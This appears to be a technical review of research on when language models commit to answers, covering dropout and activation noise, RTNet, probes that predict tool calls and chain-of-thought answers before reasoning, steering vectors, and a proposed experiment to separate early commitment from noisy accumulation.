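If sampling is the relevant noise, early commitment predicts that in individual runs q will move close to 0 or 1 well before the answer and stay there. Most of the variance p(1 − p) should disappear early, and later pushes of the same strength should change few answers. There should also be an internal state that favours the answer, because a plan that makes a calculation inevitable could produce the same curve for q without one.

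If noise accumulated over the response, we would expect many small changes in both directions, and much of the variance would remain until late in the response. The hinted responses come closest to this pattern, although they were not chosen at random. Researchers could test this properly by sampling the original responses at the same temperature as the continuations, including every response regardless of its answer, and using enough continuations to separate real changes from estimation error.

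The flat curves with sharp forks in *Forking Fast* fit neither account well. At a fork, the noise on a few logits overcomes the margin between them and determines an answer that was open until then. This is a kind of threshold crossing, but it takes only one draw and needs no build-up. In a greedy run, the ranking of the logits determines the outcome without a draw, so only the text so far and the layers' processing of it can explain why one token ranked first.

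## Dropout and other randomness in training

Dropout normally operates only during training, which limits its similarity to the noise in the accumulator model. It may look like the closest match in a transformer because it adds noise inside the forward pass, at every layer where developers apply it. Sampling adds noise only after the last layer, when the decoder picks a token.

### How dropout works

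On every training pass, dropout independently sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the remaining activations by 1 − p. The division keeps the expected value of each activation unchanged. At inference, the model runs without dropout.

Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up contributions a₁, a₂ and so on. Dropout multiplies each contribution by 0 with probability p and by 1 / (1 − p) otherwise. This multiplier has a mean of 1 and a variance of p / (1 − p), so the sum keeps its mean and has

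variance = p / (1 − p) × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

With ten contributions of 0.1 each and a dropout probability of p = 0.1, their sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.111 × 0.1 = 0.0111, so its standard deviation is about 0.105. About 35% of training passes drop nothing and give a sum of 1.11. Another 39% drop one contribution and give a sum of exactly 1. At inference the sum is always 1.

The noise is smaller when the same total comes from more units. A single contribution of 1 would give a standard deviation of 0.33, while a hundred contributions of 0.01 would give 0.033. Training with dropout therefore tends to spread information across many units.

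### Whether current language models use it

Most large language models now train without dropout. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, observes that most models after GPT-2 have abandoned it, and Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in GPT-2 and no reported dropout in LLaMA. Dropout is used to prevent overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. The usual explanation for the decline is that a model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to memorise it. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested setting dropout to zero for the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) and raising it only if training continued.

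Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia for a single epoch at different dropout rates. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Applying dropout only during the first 35% of training also gave worse results than never using it.

Randomness in training may return as developers run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards reusing the same text for many epochs, which brings overfitting back. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes a token-level form of dropout for this situation. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tests splitting repeated text into tokens slightly differently each time. On average, switching this off for the last 20% of training gave slightly better results than keeping it on throughout.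 Some developers also use ordinary dropout when they fine-tune a model on a small dataset, as Liu and colleagues did. A current model may therefore have been trained with some dropout, but this can't be assumed.

### What training noise can and cannot explain

A forward pass run after training contains no training noise, even if the model was trained with heavy dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe a transformer in which the prompt is the only variable set from outside, and note that a network with internal randomness would need more variables to represent its sources of noise.

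Dropout could still have shaped the weights to tolerate disturbance, and researchers can test this. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits while adding random noise to their hidden units. A network trained with moderate noise was about as accurate as an ordinary one with the noise off, at close to 90%, and more accurate with it on. Too much noise damaged learning. One network reached only about 35% accuracy in training, and about 60% when they reduced the noise afterwards.

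A model can learn to tolerate changes to its activations without dropout. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the leading token's logit fell. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop. Another attention layer contributed more to the logit than usual, and feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves an earlier suggestion that dropout causes such self-repair. The result shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it.

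Some self-repair may not require a learned response. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing one component can make the vector smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a case in Pythia-160M where only this rescaling could have compensated for the removed component.

Self-repair complicates tests of when a model commits to an answer. Suppose an answer would finish 1 logit ahead, and removing a layer's output reduces that lead by 2. If later layers restore 1.4, the answer still wins by 0.4. A researcher who saw only the final answer might conclude that the model had committed to it before that layer, although the answer would have lost without the repair.

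Liu and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether dropout makes a language model harder to disturb. They tried to change facts stored in BERT models trained with and without dropout. A method that edits the weights succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout, while a method that edits internal representations worked equally well in both. Editing representations is closer to a disturbance during a forward pass, so this result gives little support to the idea that dropout makes answers harder to change. A more direct test would add the same noise to the activations of otherwise identical Pythia models trained with and without dropout.

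### Training again with another seed

A training seed determines random choices such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and which activations dropout removes. A different seed produces a different model, which may answer some prompts differently. Suppose 100 models that differ only in their training seed receive the same prompt, and 70 answer "yes" while 30 answer "no". Each model still gives the same answer every time it receives that prompt, so the 70:30 split describes variation between models.

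Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, trained 60 copies each of several image networks from different initial settings and compared them with 60 people. Two of the networks, CNet and MSDNet, are deterministic after training but can answer after different amounts of computation. Only 23 of the 60 copies of CNet and 36 of the 60 copies of MSDNet took longer on harder images. Because the copies varied this much, a researcher who had trained only one of each could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the design.

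Retraining is therefore more like testing another person than repeating a trial, so it cannot substitute for the trial-to-trial variation at issue in the readiness potential.

### Leaving dropout on at inference

Researchers can put the noise back by leaving dropout on when they use a trained network. In a method called Monte Carlo dropout, they run the same input many times with different activations set to zero. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) did this with 19 small transformers, most of which read a whole text at once instead of generating text. They fine-tuned the models to judge whether answers and story continuations were correct, then ran 200 test items 100 times each.

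The effect varied widely between models. With a dropout rate of 0.1, one version of RoBERTa fell from 73.5% accuracy to 49.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across runs, close to the 3.5 points expected from random guessing on every item. The accuracy of GPT-Neo-125M did not vary at all.

Caiado and Hahsler take the absence of variation to mean that dropout rarely changed GPT-Neo's answers. The dropout setting may instead never have taken effect in that model, since model families use different names for it. ALBERT's results give some reason to doubt the setting, because its accuracy varied between runs even with dropout supposedly off. Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, as it did with reworded questions, so the flip rate for each item would be a better measure.

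They also report that dropout harms factual recall much more than reasoning. At a dropout rate of 0.6, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.3% on the factual items, and only from 50.8% to 49.7% on the reasoning items. But accuracy on the reasoning items was already near chance without dropout, so it had little room to fall. A test of commitment could have the same problem if its accuracy starts at chance.

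### Adding noise to activations

Researchers can also add a random number to each activation instead of removing some activations. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova, 2026) tests this in small digit-recognition networks whose hidden units output values between 0 and 1. Accuracy stayed near 94% until the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.14, and fell to 31.6% at 1.4.

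Noise did less harm when it was added to a unit's input instead of its output. Each unit passes its input through an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Adding 1 to an input of 0 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to an input of 4 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. Noise in the input therefore has little effect on the output of a unit that is already strongly on or off.

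Noise in an early layer also reduced accuracy more than the same noise in a later one, because the weights in between amplified it. So if a disturbance changes fewer answers at later layers, this may be only because fewer layers remain to amplify it.

### RTNet

RTNet combines noise inside a network with an explicit accumulator. Rafiei and colleagues built it from an eight-layer image network and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. An ordinary network learns one value for each weight, whereas RTNet learns a probability distribution. It makes each decision as follows:

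1. It draws a value for every weight from the learned distributions.
2. It processes the image with those weights and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each possible digit.
3. It adds each score to a running total for that digit.
4. If any total has reached the threshold, it chooses that digit. Otherwise it draws new weights and processes the same image again.

Suppose the threshold is 3, and the scores for the digit 7 on successive passes are 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The total is 2.7 after five passes and 3.1 after six, so RTNet outputs "7" on the sixth pass unless another digit's total reaches 3 first. The number of passes is its response time. A higher threshold makes it slower but more accurate, because unusual scores are more likely to cancel out.

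In the comparison with people, 60 participants each identified digits in 480 noisy images and saw every image twice. They gave a different answer the second time for 36% of the images, compared with 20% for RTNet. Both changed their answers more often when the images were harder or the instructions (for RTNet, the threshold) favoured speed. Like people, RTNet was slower when it was wrong. Rafiei and colleagues had adjusted the images and thresholds to match people's average accuracy, so the match in accuracy is not evidence for the model. RTNet's predictions for individual images are more informative. They correlated with individual people's response times about 80% as strongly as the rest of the group's average did.

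RTNet is a literal case of noisy accumulation. Each pass gives a new noisy reading of the same image, and the readings add up until a total reaches the threshold. Another run could end differently because it would use different weights. RTNet also meets Smith's requirement, because combining the readings makes it more reliable. Unlike the accumulator model of the readiness potential, it has no leak and no negative contributions, so each digit's total can only rise, although the gap between two digits' totals can still shrink.

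Unlike RTNet, a transformer's forward pass processes the prompt only once. Someone could build a system like RTNet by running a transformer repeatedly with dropout on and adding up the logits until one answer reached a threshold. The noisy accumulation would occur across passes, so it would not explain a build-up across the layers of one ordinary pass.

The folded X pattern in confidence does not show whether noise is inside a model or in its inputs. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) measured RTNet's confidence as the gap between its two highest totals, converted to a scale from 1 to 4. As the images became easier, confidence rose from 3.46 to 3.62 on correct answers and fell from 2.96 to 2.82 on errors, forming the folded X. Kumaran and colleagues produced the same pattern by varying the pictures shown to models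 with no internal noise.

### Is a noisy network evidence about the original?

Adding noise to a network creates a different system, even with the same weights, and its average behaviour can differ from the original's. For example, suppose a unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Without noise, an input of −0.5 produces 0. If noise adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the input becomes 0.5 or −1.5, so the output is 0.5 or 0, and the average output is 0.25.

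In early versions of RTNet, Rafiei and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then added noise with the same variance to every weight. The noise was too weak for some weights and too strong for others, and accumulating the scores often failed to improve accuracy. They solved this by learning a suitable amount of noise for each weight during training. RTNet's success is therefore much stronger evidence about networks that have learned to work with noise than about ordinary networks with noise added after training.

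A noisy network can still provide evidence about how stable the original network's answer is. If small noise leaves average activations and accuracy almost unchanged, the flip rate indicates how close the original pass came to another answer. The flip rate is weaker evidence when the noise reduces a model to guessing, as it did with RoBERTa. The answers may then change because the noise has broken the computation, even if the original model strongly favored one answer.

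But added noise cannot explain the original build-up, which occurred without it. If the activity wanders after noise is added, the wandering may just be that noise.

### Testing the accounts with added noise

Switching noise on at different layers to see when it stops changing the answer is an unreliable test of when the transformer has settled on that answer, because noise that starts later has fewer layers in which to accumulate. Suppose an answer finishes 3 logits ahead, and each noisy layer independently adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the gap between the answers. Noise in all 32 layers changes the answer 14% of the time, compared with 6.7% for noise in the last 16 layers and 0.13% for noise in the last 4. The rate falls in this example only because fewer layers add noise, so a similar decline in a real transformer would not by itself show that it had settled on an answer.

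A fairer test adds noise of the same strength at one layer at a time. If the layers just add their contributions, the flip rate should be about the same wherever the noise enters and depend mainly on the final margin. If later layers amplify disturbances, the flip rate should decline gradually as the noise enters at later layers. Under early commitment, it should drop sharply after the layer where the answer is settled and stay low. Self-repair could produce a similar drop if later layers recover the answer from the prompt. Copying the state into a run with a different prompt, as in the two-run test, would help separate these possibilities.

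Late threshold crossing predicts that modest noise can still change many answers near the end of the pass, mostly on prompts where the margin without noise is small. Such changes would show that those answers were unsettled, but not that accumulated noise produced them in the original run.

Neither account predicts how often models trained with different seeds should agree. Every copy might commit early, but to different answers, or all the copies might reach the same answer only in the last layer. To check whether a result is general, researchers could retrain the model, repeat the layer-by-layer test in each copy, and see whether the sharp drop occurs at a similar depth.

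## Which kinds of noise the evidence for early commitment has been tested against

Most experiments that report early commitment in language models ran many different questions once each, so the evidence varied along with features that shouldn't affect the answer. Such a result can count against threshold crossing only if the experiment varied the chosen source of noise while keeping the evidence fixed.

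### Tool calls predicted before the reasoning begins

Many language models can call tools, which are outside programs such as a weather service. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether reasoning models have already chosen to call a tool when they start to reason. They gave two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of requests. Some requests came with a suitable tool, while others had no suitable tool or left out necessary information.

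Linear probes trained on the residual stream just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Accuracy then dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and recovered by the end. The dip suggests that the decision was not yet settled when reasoning began, though the information may have moved to token positions that the probe did not read.

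Here the request varied, including its evidence. Since no probe can predict later random draws, the probe's accuracy is evidence against the view that sampling noise builds up during the reasoning and usually determines the action. It provides little evidence about whether irrelevant features of the request act as noise, because those features have already affected the state that the probe reads.

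### Answers predicted before the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each pairing of model and question type, they used 500 questions to build a probe and another 500 to test it. They sampled the responses at a temperature of 0.7. The probe read the last token of the prompt.

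The probes scored 0.988 to 1.000 on questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports questions, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Sampling noise therefore hardly influenced the answers to the anachronism and social questions, but it may have influenced those on logical deduction.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in responses that had been correct. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations. When they instead used reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, although these were among the easiest answers to predict. The early preference persisted under sampling noise but often changed when the text contradicted it. Cox and colleagues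 treat whether an answer forms early and whether it can still be revised as separate questions, because both can be true of the same answer.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the same question each time, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, where only driving gets the car washed. Jo varied the sampling seed and the standing instructions before the question. Of 210 responses, 194 recommended walking and 10 recommended driving.

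Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the model's leaning just before it made its recommendation. The oracle's reading was "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. With the question held fixed, activity just before the recommendation did not predict what the model recommended. But the design is more useful than the result, because the sample is tiny and the oracle identified "drive" in only 3 of 6 cases even when its input included the recommendation itself.

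### What a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts the output across many prompts may be detecting the strength of the evidence for that output. Suppose a probe can detect only whether a suitable tool is available. Half of the requests have one, and the model calls a tool for 95% of those requests and 5% of the others. The probe's AUROC is 0.95 across all requests but 0.5 among those with a suitable tool, because it gives the same reading for all of them.

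A noisy accumulator would produce the same results. The evidence sets the average change in the total at each step, so anyone who knows that average can usually predict the winner before the total has moved.

The probes in these studies seem to detect more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions, yet the probe predicted its answers almost perfectly, including most of its errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting whether Gemma 3 27B would answer or abstain, but only 0.64 for predicting whether it was right.

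This still doesn't establish that a decision has been made. In the model of perceptual choice that Kumaran and colleagues tested, the system's representation of the evidence already includes noise, so that representation also predicts errors. A probe could be reading this representation even if the rest of the computation could still overturn it.

The probe could instead be detecting the next word. Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B on synthetic reasoning problems that the model solved correctly, at the token just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. Another, trained on the same states to identify the model's final answer, was right 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected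 from guessing.

The pattern reversed for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, even before any option had appeared. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so their results don't show what caused the reversal. Esakkiraja and Cox and their colleagues probed before the reasoning started, which largely avoids confusing commitment with the next word but still allows confusion with the evidence.

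### What steering adds and leaves open

A probe can pick up activity that has no effect on the output, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the models. Like Zur and colleagues, they used a difference between two averages, in this case the average early state before tool calls minus the average early state before other responses. Adding this vector encouraged tool calls, and subtracting it discouraged them.

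Overall, the paper reports that adding the vector changed the model's action in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings with reasoning switched on, individual results ranged from 11 to 79%. In one case, a user asked for a song when the only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but with the vector added, its reasoning justified setting the volume to 100, and it did so. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no actions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

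However, pushing an accumulator towards its threshold also changes its output, even if the accumulator has not yet committed to one. When Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B towards tool calls on their main benchmark at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, the action changed in 16%, 38% and 62% of cases. These rates are almost exactly what we would expect if the cases' distances from a fixed boundary were normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 6. Three points are too few to confirm this model, but the fit shows that the data don't require commitment.

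Cases that resist steering may simply be easy, rather than committed early. In the same experiment, the model's original reasoning averaged 158 tokens in the cases that resisted the strongest steering and 420 in those that changed. Resistant cases had clearly shorter reasoning in seven of the eight comparisons across models, benchmarks and directions. The results for GLM-Z1-9B are a better hint of commitment. On the main benchmark, steering it away from tool calls changed about 10% of its actions at every strength. If the cases lay at varying distances from a decision boundary, stronger steering should have changed more of them. The other 90% may have been firmly settled, or the steering vector may have missed whatever controlled them.

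The position where the vector is added also matters. Esakkiraja and colleagues added their vector while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. Cox and colleagues added theirs only after the prompt, so they never altered the early state that their probe had read. They acknowledge that the vector may partly have worked by favouring a particular answer token at the end. Their vector changed more answers than random perpendicular vectors of the same length, although at high strength the random vectors also changed about half of the answers, as guessing would.

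*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a direction associated with confidence made models settle on an answer at least as effectively as pushing along a direction for commitment itself. This effect fits a threshold even more naturally, since a model that stopped reasoning once its confidence reached some level would behave this way.

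### A sharp boundary in the reasoning

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. This avoids the problem Zhang and colleagues identified, that a greedy run left to continue must reach its original answer.

At each cut, Scalena and colleagues recorded the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the first token of the forced answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. Confidence then stayed high, even when the model later questioned or rechecked its answer.

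Every response has a sentence where confidence in the correct answer rises the most. The researchers kept only responses in which reasoning raised that confidence by at least 0.5 in total, though the rise did not have to happen in one sentence.

Measuring probability also exaggerates jumps. Suppose the logit gap between two answers is −6, −2, 2 and 6 after four successive sentences. The probability of the favoured answer goes from 0.2% to 12%, 88% and 99.8%. The middle rise is more than six times as large as each of the other two, even though the gap grows by 4 each time. Steady growth over a few sentences could therefore look like a sudden commitment. Steady growth is a less likely explanation if the gap had to keep growing at that rate over dozens of sentences. Plotting the gap would show whether it grew steadily or jumped.

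Scalena and colleagues also tested how well answers withstood errors. On competition problems, they changed a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction and again forced an answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answers kept when the errors came before the boundary | Answers kept when the errors came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

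This is better evidence of commitment than the jump, because the researchers varied a stated source of noise while keeping the question the same. It is relevant to the idea that errors in the written reasoning push the model towards one answer or another. It does not test rounding error or sampling noise.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, however. When the researchers put errors before the boundary, they also removed all the later text, which might have corrected them. When they put errors after it, the original calculation remained intact in the prompt, so the model could read the answer from there even if no internal state had determined it. Even then, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers.

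When gpt-oss-20b was sampled several times on the same mathematics problem, it often favoured the same wrong answers along the way. In a typical pair of responses, 71% of the distinct guesses made in either appeared in both. Random variation alone would rarely produce the same wrong answers when so many are possible, so the problems themselves probably lead the model to particular mistakes. Sampling still matters, since Bigelow and colleagues found that a single sampled token can redirect a response.

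### A fixed depth in the network

The main evidence for early commitment across the layers of a single pass is the "hard decision layer", which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal identified from the average rank of the eventual answer. Within each model, its depth was almost the same for every subject. It was layer 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B on all four datasets, and layer 18 in Llama-3.1-8B on three of the four. On common-sense questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's leading option rose at that layer from 26%, about chance, to 87%, and was 86% at the end of the pass. Fine-tuning on similar questions left the layer unchanged in nearly every case.

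If small random contributions from many layers decided the answer, different questions should cross the boundary at different depths. In Qwen3-4B, the change is sharp and occurs at one depth, which is evidence against gradual accumulation, at least as measured with the logit lens.

The lens ranked only the labels A to D, so the model might select the content of an answer earlier and convert it to a letter at layer 25. Results with Roman numerals as labels give this idea some support. Accuracy was 57% at layer 25 and 77% by the end, compared with 70% and 72% for letters, so the label format affects how sharp the transition looks.

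The evidence, the wording and the correct option all varied together across the 100 questions from each dataset. The experiment shows a common depth at which answers become readable, but not whether the option leading at that depth would still lead if irrelevant wording changed or new evidence were introduced in later layers.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, found a related pattern in 28 open models. They measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of activations. This dimension rose and then fell across the layers, and in most models it peaked near the layer where confident answers first appeared. Because the measure summarises many prompts, it cannot show when a model settled on its answer to any one of them.

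The depth also varies between models and tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer often rises sharply near the final layers. In one model, removing the direction associated with the answer changed whether the response was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in late layers. An answer that still depends on late layers may not have been settled early, but those layers may also just be carrying a settled answer to the output.

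### Persistence in brains and language models

A settled decision should fade slowly once it has formed. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026), a preprint from October, compares brain recordings with five language models on this property. It describes the activity at each step by a short vector, x, and the input by another, u, and fits

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

The matrix A describes how activity carries over from one step to the next, and B describes the effect of the input. The measure of persistence is the size of A's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern shrinks at each step. At 0.90, 35% of a disturbance to that pattern remains after ten steps, compared with 48% at 0.93.

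The brain recordings came from rats that judged whether they heard more clicks on the left or the right. Earlier researchers had estimated when the rat committed to a choice on each trial, and checked that later clicks no longer influenced that choice. The effect was modest: persistence rose after commitment in 75 of 115 recording sessions, and the median change across all sessions was an increase of 0.016.

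The language models continued statements that were missing their final word, with each new token counting as one step. The study found no significant rise in persistence around the token that began the missing word in any of 30 tests in a first experiment or 24 in a follow-up.

This is weak evidence that no rise exists. The confidence intervals were between 0.5 and 2.9 wide, at least thirty times the size of the rise in rats. Most of the models had only 14 to 16 usable statements in the follow-up. In simulations, the measure also became unreliable when a system's input depended on its own state, as happens when a model takes the tokens it has just generated as input.

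The timing is also a problem, because the researchers estimated an internal moment of commitment in the rats but used the appearance of the answer in the language models. If a model had committed several tokens earlier, the rise would have happened before the answer appeared. The models also did not need to keep an answer in memory after writing it, while a rat must hold its choice until it can act. The tasks called for short answers, so long reasoning remains untested.

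The experiment varied the statements but added no separate noise to repeated runs of the same statement, so it doesn't favour either account of how language models reach an answer. The check on the rats' commitment times is more useful because it directly tests whether new evidence can still change the choice.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A language model could do a written version of the clicks task. It would read ten short reviews, six preferring product A and four preferring product B, followed by some further reviews, and then name the product that more reviewers preferred. The order of preferences would stay fixed because models weight positions differently. Only the reviewers' names and the phrasing would vary, drawn from a list with stated probabilities. Greedy decoding and fixed-order arithmetic would remove variation from sampling and rounding.

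The experiment would then proceed as follows:

1. Run 400 versions of each set of reviews, with neutral filler in place of the further reviews. Keep the sets where the wording sometimes changes the answer, because a constant answer leaves nothing to predict.
2. Record the activations after the tenth review and train a probe to predict the final answer. Test it on new sets, comparing only versions with the same evidence. With answers split 280 to 120, guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03, so a score of 0.6 would be convincing.
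3. Replace the filler with three reviews that oppose the predicted answer, and measure how far they move the final logit margin.
4. Measure the normal effect of those three reviews by placing them after ten reviews that leave the model almost undecided.

If the original probe measured only the strength of the evidence, its accuracy would fall to chance in the second step. The later steps are necessary because a model can keep its answer despite contrary evidence without having committed to it. Suppose one product leads by 3 logits after the tenth review, and the opposing reviews normally move the margin by 2. An accumulator and a committed model would both still choose that product, but the accumulator's lead would shrink to 1 while the committed model's would stay close to 3.

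| Account | Can early activity predict the answer when the evidence is the same? | Effect of later opposing reviews on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Yes, accurately | Much smaller than normal |
| Noise that accumulates until late | Only partly, improving with each review | Normal |
| An early bias that persists without commitment | Yes, accurately | Normal |

Prediction alone cannot distinguish commitment from an early bias, so probe results need the second measurement. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends comparing probes with the model's own answer margins, checking whether a preference persists, and intervening on it. A large lead might gradually weaken the effect of new reviews without any commitment. Repeating the test after each review, and comparing versions with equal leads, would show whether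 the effect falls suddenly or shrinks gradually as the lead grows.

To test sampling noise in a reasoning model, researchers would keep the prompt fixed and vary only the seed. They would have to take the early state from partway through the reasoning, because all runs are the same before the first sampled token. By that point the texts differ, so the probe would need to predict the answer better than a classifier given only the text.

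In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a Llama model that could search for documents on 100 questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.5. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were more alike across runs of a question, those runs also varied less in length (correlation −0.35). But similarity between the retrieved texts predicted the variation in length better (−0.63), and the association with internal states disappeared after accounting for those texts.
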